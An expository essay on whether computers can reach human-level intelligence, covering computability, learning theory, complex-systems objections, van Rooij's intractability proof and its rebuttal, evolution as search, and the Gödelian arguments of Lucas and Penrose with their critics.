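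Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested longer thinking more directly in *s1*. When their model tried to finish, they could add the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. This raised its score on the same competition from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of two questions out of only 30. The benefit levelled off after several additions.

Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but added irrelevant probabilities that the fruits were particular varieties. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned because they used the extra information in their reasoning, a problem that a Turing machine with the right program never has.

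If answers can be checked, as formal proofs can, a model can also keep trying until it succeeds. With a 1 per cent chance on each independent attempt, it has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within about 460. But if its chance is one in 2<sup>100</sup>, it would need 2<sup>100</sup> attempts on average, which is as impractical as Gödel's brute-force search. Extra time therefore helps most with problems that the model already has a small but realistic chance of solving on each attempt.

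The forum post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* uses this kind of reasoning to restate the dispute over language models. It describes an imaginary world whose only sorting method is to insert each item into its place in a list, which takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps. Sceptics there keep claiming, wrongly, that the method will never sort a list of some particular size. They would do better to object that it is inefficient, since other methods need only about n × log n steps. For a million items, insertion takes about a trillion steps, while the faster methods take about 20 million. Likewise, someone who doubts that language models can match people has a stronger case for saying that the models will be too inefficient than for saying that a particular task is impossible for them.

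Settling that version of the dispute means measuring costs. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, proposes a way to do this for theorem proving. For a system M, a statement T and a computing budget B, he defines

p<sub>M</sub>(T | B)

as the probability that M proves T within the budget. The system's "horizon" is the set of statements for which this probability reaches some chosen level, such as one half. To estimate it, researchers would use theorems that people have already proved but that the system has never seen. Runge's proposal still needs an agreed unit of computing, but it replaces "enough time" with a quantity that can differ from one theorem to the next and that falls as systems improve.

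## Does the existence of an algorithm mean that we can find it?

Estimates of running time assume that we already have the program. Line 2 of the two-branch argument implies that a suitable program exists for any computable capability, but it gives no way to find it. Sometimes no general method can find the right program, even when that program is only one line long.

The halting problem shows that an algorithm can exist even when no general method can find it. For any one program P, either a one-line program that prints "halts" or one that prints "runs for ever" gives the correct answer. But a method that picked the right one for every P would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

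This doesn't give human programmers an advantage over machines, since nobody has shown that people can do it either. But it does mean that even if some program has a capability, we need further evidence that we can write or train that program, and the evidence needed may differ from one capability to the next.

### The regress argument

The post *AI is not enough* argues that machines could never find new algorithms entirely by themselves. If a problem has an algorithmic solution, either another algorithm or something non-algorithmic has to pick out the right algorithm. A machine has only algorithms, so it has to use another one, which something must also have picked out. This chain can't go back forever, so something non-algorithmic must have started it. The post concludes that however much a machine improves itself, there will always be a better starting program that only a non-algorithmic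 intelligence could find.

Several commenters reply by tracing where a computer's rules come from. The rules come from programmers, whose brains come from culture and biological evolution, which in turn come from the laws of nature. As far as anyone knows, those laws are algorithmic too, perhaps with some randomness. One commenter points out that the deliberate choices go back only as far as a human being, whom nobody designed. Another allows that God might have put intelligence into the first thinking creature, but argues that this creature could still design a second, and the second a third, by purely algorithmic means. Later creatures would then not need non-algorithmic help, even if the first one did.

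The same reasoning works in reverse. If people solve problems by non-algorithmic means, those means must have come from somewhere, and by the same logic something algorithmic must have come first. One reply is that the chain could start with something fundamentally indeterminate, as quantum mechanics suggests. But if a chance event can start a chain of non-algorithms, it can also start a chain of algorithms.

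The author eventually concedes that the argument fails if the universe started with an algorithm, namely its laws. The fallback claim is that these laws show a deeper order, which no algorithm could have produced and which may still be at work. Even if this is true, it gives no reason to think that an engineer needs that deeper order to write a program.

The post also argues that no algorithm can derive the axioms of arithmetic from anything weaker, yet people found them. A commenter replies that this confuses deriving axioms within a formal system with finding them in the first place. Within the system, you can't derive the axioms without assuming them or something equally strong. But Giuseppe Peano, after whom the usual axioms are named, arrived at them by some process in his brain, which may have been algorithmic. Fixed rules can also produce new rules. A computer whose circuits handle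 only 32 digits at a time can still work with numbers of any length, because a program can combine many small operations. Similarly, a program that obeys fixed rules could propose new axioms and try them out, which Turing's machine for listing proofs never does.

The size of the search is a better reason for doubt. One commenter notes that nobody could test every string of 1,000 binary digits, and that an intelligent program might well need more than 1,000. Another replies that better searches exist. A search can be limited to strings that obey the grammar of a programming language, or it can assemble new programs from pieces of old ones. Researchers at the University of Illinois used the second method to produce small utilities from their descriptions in a manual and a large collection of example code. These utilities were about as complicated as the command that lists the files in a folder.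 Both methods rely on prior knowledge of what useful programs look like, and we may not have enough of that knowledge to find a program for human intelligence.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody will ever find the algorithm. They argue that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of it. In their view, equations can capture what they call logic systems, such as most machines, but can't fully capture complex systems, which include all organisms and most of the natural world. They accept that the brain is physical, and their objection doesn't concern computing speed.

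Much of their case depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long history has the same average as all the possible histories taken together:

lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of the quantity X over a single history of length T, as T grows without limit. E[X] is its average over all possible histories. Rolls of a fair die are ergodic because rolling one die a million times gives about the same average as rolling a million dice once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the average over time never converges.

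Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin determines whether your wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40 per cent. The average growth factor is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. But someone who wins as often as they lose ends every two rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what they had. Their growth factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. If a huge number of people each start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth will be about £13,000, but the typical player will have about 52 pence. A few enormous winners account for the difference.

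The distinction matters for machine learning, which relies on averages over past data. Training looks for a program f with a small average error on n examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an input, y<sub>i</sub> is the right output for it, and ℓ measures how wrong the program's output is. A small average error guarantees good performance on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past data do not reveal.

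Non-ergodicity alone can't be the obstacle, because the gamble is non-ergodic and very easy to model. Two lines of code can simulate it, and anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out both multipliers and how often each occurs. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Those systems also gain and lose parts, draw energy from outside, change with their context and behave chaotically. The claim that nobody can model them well enough therefore depends on all these features together, and no theorem proves that it follows from them.

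Landgrebe and Smith hold that people respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But a brain, too, can draw only on the past, both its owner's experience and the conditions in which its owner's ancestors survived. If the past could never equip a system for new circumstances, brains would fail as well. Landgrebe and Smith don't say that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them, so they need some other reason why learning from the past works for brains but could never work for programs.

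They also expect machines to fail on sequences of symbols that are absent from their training material. This prediction already looks doubtful. They attribute much of language models' success on standard tests to leaked questions, but a leak can't explain how an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because the faster algorithm that Aaronson describes was new.

### Do we need a perfect model?

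Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book contains an earlier and fuller version of this argument. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) separates two claims that he thinks the book conflates. The "Epistemic Cannot" is the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and compare it to the unsolvability of the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence consists of failures of "known", "available" or "existing" methods, which support only the first claim.

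Landgrebe and Smith consider the possibility of new mathematics, but argue that it would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that, contrary to their view, describes such systems as algorithmic.

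The practical claim could still be true without a proof. Nobody has a complete model of a brain, and perhaps nobody ever will. Rapaport's more important reply is that artificial intelligence may not need one. The book treats software emulation of the brain as the only way to reach human-level intelligence, whereas he thinks a program could get the same results by different means. People also vary, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range.

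Self-driving cars illustrate the difference in standards. Landgrebe and Smith say that such cars need the reliability of mathematical proof, and that this is unattainable in traffic. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either. The cars might have kinds of accident that people never cause, but he thinks the total number of serious accidents is what counts. People drive, talk and plan with very incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport suspects that they can do so only because the models are incomplete, since anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act.

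In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems cannot be adequately modelled, and asks what would follow about the brain. He reconstructs one of the book's arguments roughly as follows.

1. No computation can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
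4. So brains are not computers.

Simon finds that "cope" changes meaning between the second line and the third. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, nobody copes. We can't predict whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so we pack sun cream and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If "cope" means only muddling through, people do cope, but the third line is no longer supported, because rules of thumb such as "pack both" are easy to compute.

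The book also argues that the brain is a complex system, so nobody can emulate it and it can't be a computer. Simon distinguishes copying a particular person, which chaos may prevent, from producing another intelligence of the same general kind. He compares the latter to 1980s drum machines, which couldn't reproduce a human drummer's tiny irregularities but still made music. He adds that nobody can copy an artificial neural network exactly without knowing its weights, yet it runs on a computer, so being unable to copy something doesn't show that it isn't computational.

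Rapaport and Simon together remove the main reason to think the search must fail. It could still fail, because even a program that needs no perfect model of the brain may be very hard to find.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Some supporters of neural networks think that a theorem from 1989 settles the matter. George Cybenko proved one version, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another. The theorem concerns simple networks that compute

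g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where x is a list of input numbers. The network multiplies the inputs by the weights in a table A, adds the numbers in b, applies a fixed curve σ to each result, and combines the results using a second table of weights, C. The curve might be S-shaped, rising smoothly from 0 to 1.

For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error ε > 0, a large enough network has some choice of A, b and C that keeps g(x) within ε of f(x) throughout the region. This is the universal approximation theorem, and it holds for every continuous σ that is not a polynomial.

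With one input, it is fairly easy to see why. A very steep S-curve is almost a step, and subtracting a second step that begins a little further along leaves a narrow block. Enough blocks of the right heights will follow any continuous curve, like the bars of a bar chart. For a gentle curve, 100 blocks might give an accuracy of about 1 per cent. But dividing a space of ten inputs just as finely would take 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, blocks. Better-designed networks often need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical number.

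The theorem also provides no way to find the weights. In the bar-chart construction, the heights come from f itself, and someone who wants a network that proves theorems doesn't have f, only some examples of theorems with their proofs. The lookup table had the same drawback, since nobody could fill it in without already knowing the answers. Landgrebe and Smith therefore call the theorem an existence result, which doesn't guarantee that training on finite data will find suitable weights.

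They add that the theorem covers only a fixed function on a fixed region, whereas the right way to behave keeps changing. But behaviour that changes with circumstances can still be a fixed function of everything that has happened so far, which is how Aaronson treats conversation. The remaining problem is learning that function from limited experience.

Simon thinks that Landgrebe and Smith underrate the theorem, because a tool that can approximate any continuous function is remarkable. The theorem does at least change what sceptics need to show. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to language models by whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a computational process. He finds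 that a surprising number are actually about learning, even when they appear to make a stronger claim.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued them badly, and in 2020 Bender and Koller argued that no model trained only on text could solve the problem. GPT-3, a much larger model of the same type, could do such sums that same year. Suitable weights had presumably existed all along, and more training on more text found them.

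### A claimed proof that learning must fail

A proof that no method could learn to behave like a person would support the sceptic far more than a few failures would. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have such a proof. They accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, so an algorithm for it exists. But they argue that finding a human-like algorithm from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any practical method.

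Their proof features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her only limit is that the program she produces must fit in her computer's memory.

The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia's program A must satisfy

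Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of a situation. If ten out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, choosing at random works 1 per cent of the time, and her program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complicated, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't even have to succeed every time she uses it.

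Van Rooij and colleagues prove that Ingenia's task is intractable by connecting it to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, you have an endless supply of examples, each a string of n binary digits followed by one further digit. You know that either a short, fast program always predicts the further digit from the string, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true.

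Even a short program can be very hard to find. For example, the extra digit might come from a good cipher with a secret key. A program containing the key would predict every digit, but without the key, the digits would look like coin tosses. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most experts believe that the hardest problems in NP have no efficient solution, and if they are right, Perfect-vs-Chance has none either.

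If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She would give it the examples as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A predicting program must exist if any of several attempts did clearly better than chance, and almost certainly doesn't exist if none did. But no efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

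Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems. They add that building a mind one part at a time won't help, because assembling the parts would be intractable too.

The journal that published the proof later accepted a rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the symbol D, which stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task. In the proof, D stands for any distribution that a fast program could sample from, including ones produced by ciphers. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. It does not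 show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no efficient method can learn.

If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would work for almost any learning task. Its steps would be the same if ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, replaced Ingenia's data. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to classify those photographs well. Guerzhoy gives an even simpler case, in which the same reasoning would make it intractable for a program to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

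Giving Ingenia ideal conditions doesn't make the conclusion follow. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have a harder job than she does, so they must face at least as much difficulty. But the proof requires her method to work on every distribution, which makes her job harder than theirs in one crucial respect. Satisfiability, for example, is hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since its results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. That claim is too strong, because ciphers depend in practice on some problems being hard, but the reasoning behind it is a fair objection to this proof.

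Someone might try to repair the proof with human behaviour that does resemble a cipher, such as encrypting messages, since nobody could learn to predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy replies that hiding the key from the learner makes the problem unnatural. Another person couldn't predict the results either, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't show that it fell short of a human. To match the person who wrote the message, a machine would only have to learn to encrypt with its own key, and encryption programs already exist.

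A sound proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Averaged over all conceivable problems, no learner does better than any other, but real problems have structure that suits some learners. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small feature detectors across the whole picture, which works well because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Perhaps no one will ever find the right biases for learning to behave like a person. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that someone will, but his reply does seem to show that the original proof doesn't count against human-level AI.

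### Programs that nobody designed

At least one search process has found human-level intelligence. Evolution produced brains that prove theorems, although it had no plan, no model of a brain and no understanding of mathematics.

It can't have done this by blind guessing. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it holds about six billion binary digits. If 10<sup>40</sup> cells have lived on Earth and each tried a different genome, that would be enough to try every string of only about 133 binary digits.

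Evolution did better because it kept partial successes and varied them. Suppose a lock has 100 switches, each of which can be up or down. If the lock opens only when every switch is right and gives no clues before then, you may have to try all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, you need at most 100 moves. Evolution gets something like these clicks, because a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful to an animal long before its descendants have eyes. A good cipher gives no such clues, because its designers made sure that a nearly correct key works no better than any other wrong key.

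Guerzhoy's 2026 paper uses evolution to argue against claims that human-level language is intractable. If no efficient physical process could produce creatures that talk, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth or the assumptions behind the claim, such as P ≠ NP, are false. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. A sceptic could reply, as Guerzhoy mentions, that however rare such planets are, anyone who asks the question must live on one where evolution succeeded. Octopuses and crows are some evidence against this reply, since they evolved flexible problem-solving separately from primates, but only one surviving species does mathematics. Evolution also had a whole planet and nearly four billion years, so its success doesn't show that engineers could repeat it with the resources they have.

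Landgrebe and Smith could object that evolution produced living bodies, not software, and so never needed a mathematical model of intelligence. That is true, but it undermines the idea that making an intelligent system requires such a model. Rapaport makes a similar point about engineering: people build steam engines and computers, though Landgrebe and Smith list both among the systems that defy full mathematical analysis.

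Training a neural network is also a search that keeps partial successes, and its feedback is much more detailed. The training program repeatedly adjusts each weight w according to the rule

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the average error on some examples and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The slope ∂L/∂w gives the direction in which a small change in that weight would increase the error, so the program moves the weight the other way. A technique called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together, in roughly the time it takes to run the network a few times. A network with a billion weights therefore gets a billion hints at every step, whereas an animal's death gives evolution very little information about which of its genes were to blame.

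People can obtain an algorithm without ever understanding it. Training has found programs that nobody knew how to write. Before 2012, no one could have listed the rules the ImageNet network uses to tell dog breeds apart. Its designers chose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, and training set its tens of millions of weights.

The method is not guaranteed to succeed. It can settle on weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist elsewhere. It also rewards whatever lowers the measured error, which may not be what the designers wanted. If every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow, a network may learn to recognise snow. The method also needs feedback, though this need not come from recorded data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that practical skill, which people exercise without conscious thought, will stay beyond machines because nobody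 could supply the relevant training data. But evolution had no recorded data either. Its feedback was which animals survived and bred, and a robot learning to carry a tray can get feedback from whether it drops the glasses.

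## Gödel's theorem and the claim that human insight is not algorithmic

The strongest argument for the non-computable branch is that no program can match human insight in mathematics. It starts from a theorem that Gödel published in 1931, which shows that any fixed set of mechanical rules cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. Yet mathematicians seem able to see that these statements are true. If they can always do so, they are not following such rules. Most logicians reject the argument, but explaining where it goes wrong takes some care.

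### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system has an exact language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences. A computer can check any proof in the system, and given enough time it can list every sentence the system proves. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which deals with whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, including 0 = 1, so it is useless.

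Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, as Turing later did with machines. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, which a system that can do arithmetic is able to express. For any such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G(F) that amounts to this:

G(F): no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F

Suppose that F proves G(F). The proof has a code number, and F can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of G(F). So F also proves that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F), and F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F). G(F) is the statement that F cannot prove G(F), so if F is consistent, G(F) is true. This is the central argument of the first incompleteness theorem.

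The reasoning is so elementary that F can carry it out too. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. Then F proves

Con(F) → G(F)

or "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove Con(F), one more step would give it G(F), which a consistent F cannot prove. So F cannot prove Con(F) either, and this is the second incompleteness theorem. PA can also prove the reverse, that G(F) implies Con(F), so the two sentences stand or fall together, as the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*.

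A stronger system can often prove what a weaker one cannot. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a hierarchy of such systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, can. Third-order arithmetic then proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

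### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine.

1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F) as a truth.
3. A human mind can see that G(F) is true.
4. So this machine is not a complete model of the mind.
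5. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas did not think machines were generally inferior, and he expected engineers to be able to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. But he did not expect them to build one machine that simulated every piece. He compared this to the fact that every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. So he accepts the weaker reading of the two-branch argument's conclusion, that for each human capability some machine can have it, and denies only that one machine could have them all.

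Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950, saying that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has not beaten all machines at once, and that another machine may answer it correctly. Lucas replies that the question is whether any single machine could equal the mind. He treats the debate as a game in which the mechanist presents a machine and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas gets another turn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes his later description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof", rather than a single conclusive proof.

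A machine could be programmed to add G(F) to its system, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on for ever. But a finite rule generates the whole series, so the machine still corresponds to one formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Logicians since Turing have continued the process along the infinite ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the ordinary whole numbers. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm laid down in advance can organise all the stages. Lucas assumes that a mind can always take the next step, but nobody has shown this, and the descriptions of later stages eventually become too complicated for any actual person to follow.

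### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

The third step is the disputed one. Gödel's theorem establishes that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To outdo F, a person has to know that F is consistent. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, before Lucas's paper appeared.

Mathematicians have good reasons to think that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a machine that runs second-order arithmetic can prove it. The relevant system is the one that would capture everything a person can prove, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that it might be as complicated as the brain. If we are machines of this kind and our reasoning is sound, Gödel's theorem implies that we cannot prove our own system consistent by that reasoning alone. A mechanist would therefore expect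 us to be unable to prove it.

The consistency of even a short system can be hard to judge. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a certain calculation will never find a counterexample. If the hypothesis were false, PA could check the counterexample and refute it, so the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. Someone who could tell whether any given system was consistent could answer every question of this type, which no algorithm can do. Lucas cannot start by assuming that people have this ability, because that assumption already contains his conclusion.

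The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to know which one. *Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a short dialogue. An experimenter shows a mathematician a program T and says that it computes everything the mathematician will say. The mathematician reasons that T must be sound, since it matches a sound mathematician, and so G(T) must be true. The experimenter asks whether the mathematician will now assert G(T). But the mathematician has no basis for asserting G(T) without knowing that T is the right program, and has only the experimenter's word for that.

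A brain scan might show which program the brain was running. Chalmers replies that the scan would be outside evidence, and no contradiction follows if a machine learns from such evidence that its own system is consistent. Gödel's theorem limits only what the machine can prove from its own axioms.

Lucas argues that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency without a formal proof. He says we have to assume we are consistent to think at all, and we can resolve to withdraw one side of any contradiction we discover. This is sensible, but it lowers the standard from proof to justified confidence. A machine could keep a list of its theorems and a separate list of sentences it had good reason to believe but had not proved, and put G(F) on the second. Lucas could then look for the Gödel sentence of the two lists combined, but he would again need some reason to think the combination was consistent.

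### People and machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Savelyev notes that Turing saw that one could avoid the argument's conclusion by denying that people are fundamentally consistent. Lucas reports that Putnam suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops any that turn out to cause contradictions.

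Lucas answers that people's contradictions are like a machine's occasional malfunctions. A truly inconsistent system would prove any statement, whereas people reject some statements and usually correct themselves when someone points out a contradiction. He also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency with a special rule. For example, when it proves both a statement and its denial, it might reject the one with the longer proof. Lucas objects that such a machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another merely for convenience. He also argues that Rogers's machine must choose its new axioms either at random, which is not intelligent, or by rules, in which case he can apply Gödel's method to the rules.

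This last reply does not distinguish what the machine accepts at some time from what it keeps for good. A Turing machine can list everything that Rogers's machine ever accepts, but the list includes the mistakes, so it may well be inconsistent. The statements that Rogers's machine accepts and never drops may be consistent, but there may be no algorithm for listing them, just as there is none for listing the final answers of the trial-and-error procedures that Putnam studied in 1965. Gödel's theorem in its usual form applies only to a list that is both consistent and computable. It may therefore not apply to an ordinary computer that corrects its mistakes, and such a computer is much more like a working mathematician than a machine that never errs is.

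Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, says that individual mathematicians' errors don't affect his argument, because mathematicians can correct them by an impersonal standard and the argument concerns what they can perceive in principle. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be too. Chalmers also prefers not to rest the case for machines on human error. He thinks it would be strange if people could recognise Gödel sentences only because their reasoning was unsound. He grants that human reasoning is fundamentally sound and looks for a different mistake in Penrose's argument.

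### Penrose's two arguments

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose tried to show that we could know the consistency of our own system.

1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following an algorithm, F.
2. Mathematics consists of arguments that people can understand and reduce to obvious steps, so they can see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so they can also see that G(F) is true.
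4. F cannot prove G(F), so they are not following F after all.

The second step mixes up the steps of a proof with the process that finds and judges them. A mathematician can see that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones without knowing anything about the brain activity that makes this seem obvious. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose defended this second step by treating F as a set of axioms and rules that people could inspect one by one. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of the entire brain. Logicians can turn any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

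Penrose accepts that an algorithm whose soundness nobody could recognise is logically possible, but he finds it far-fetched because it would have to deal correctly with questions beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and such questions did not affect whether our ancestors survived. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computable. This is a reason to expect a general ability instead of one specialised for set theory, but a general ability might be computable. The critics accept the narrower conclusion that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound.

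*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Penrose later restated it briefly, using "I am F" to mean that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to people.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because human methods of proof are sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra statement "I am F".
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
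4. But I have just worked out G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, which is the sort of reasoning F′ is meant to capture.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, or any other formal system.

Chalmers regards this as much the better argument, and free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. He thinks the trouble lies in the assumption that we know for certain that our own reasoning is sound, because this leads to a contradiction even without the supposition that we are machines. Take a reasoner who can do arithmetic, knows what it believes and draws ordinary inferences. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe S". The reasoner can then argue:

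1. If I believed S, I would believe that I do not believe S. Since I know what I believe, I would also believe that I do. My beliefs would be inconsistent.
2. My beliefs are consistent.
3. So I do not believe S, which means that S is true.

The reasoner now believes S, and its beliefs are inconsistent for the reason given in the first line. No step assumes that the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but cannot be certain of it.

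Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if we consider only assertions that a particular program never halts. A non-computable reasoner could privately know that all its assertions of this type are true, because S is not a statement of this type. For a computable reasoner, S would be one, since "I never assert S" would mean that a certain program never prints S. So a computable reasoner could not have even this limited self-trust.

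That seems to answer Chalmers's general point, but it leaves Penrose relying on the claim that mathematicians have this self-trust with mathematical certainty. Their history suggests otherwise. In 1902 the philosopher Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system from which Gottlob Frege had hoped to derive arithmetic. Penrose rightly counts Frege's mistake as correctable, but being able to correct a mistake once somebody finds it is different from knowing beforehand that there are none.

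The new argument is also hard to state precisely, because it applies truth and provability to sentences that are themselves about truth and provability. The ancient liar paradox, "this sentence is false", arises in the same way. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a formal system called DTK for expressing and examining the argument. Savelyev tries to avoid the difficulty by using only Turing machines and a weaker assumption of soundness. He concludes that, in a certain simple physical set-up, at least one person cannot be both computable and sound in a specified sense. A critic can still deny that the person is sound.

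Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion. He also found several technical errors in it. For example, Penrose had said that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always produces another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent because PA cannot refute the axiom, but its Gödel sentence implies that PA is consistent, so adding that sentence contradicts the axiom. Feferman did not think the errors themselves ruined Penrose's case, and Penrose corrected the main one in later printings.

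### Accurate and trusted machines

A recent theorem uses the same reasoning but makes its assumption about consistency explicit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once, as they define these terms. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assumes it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

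The simplest version of the proof adapts the one for the halting problem. Someone writes a program that queries a system A about whether the program itself always finishes. If A outputs yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A cannot output yes, because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So the program finishes, and anyone who trusts A to be accurate can work this out, although A can never output that answer.

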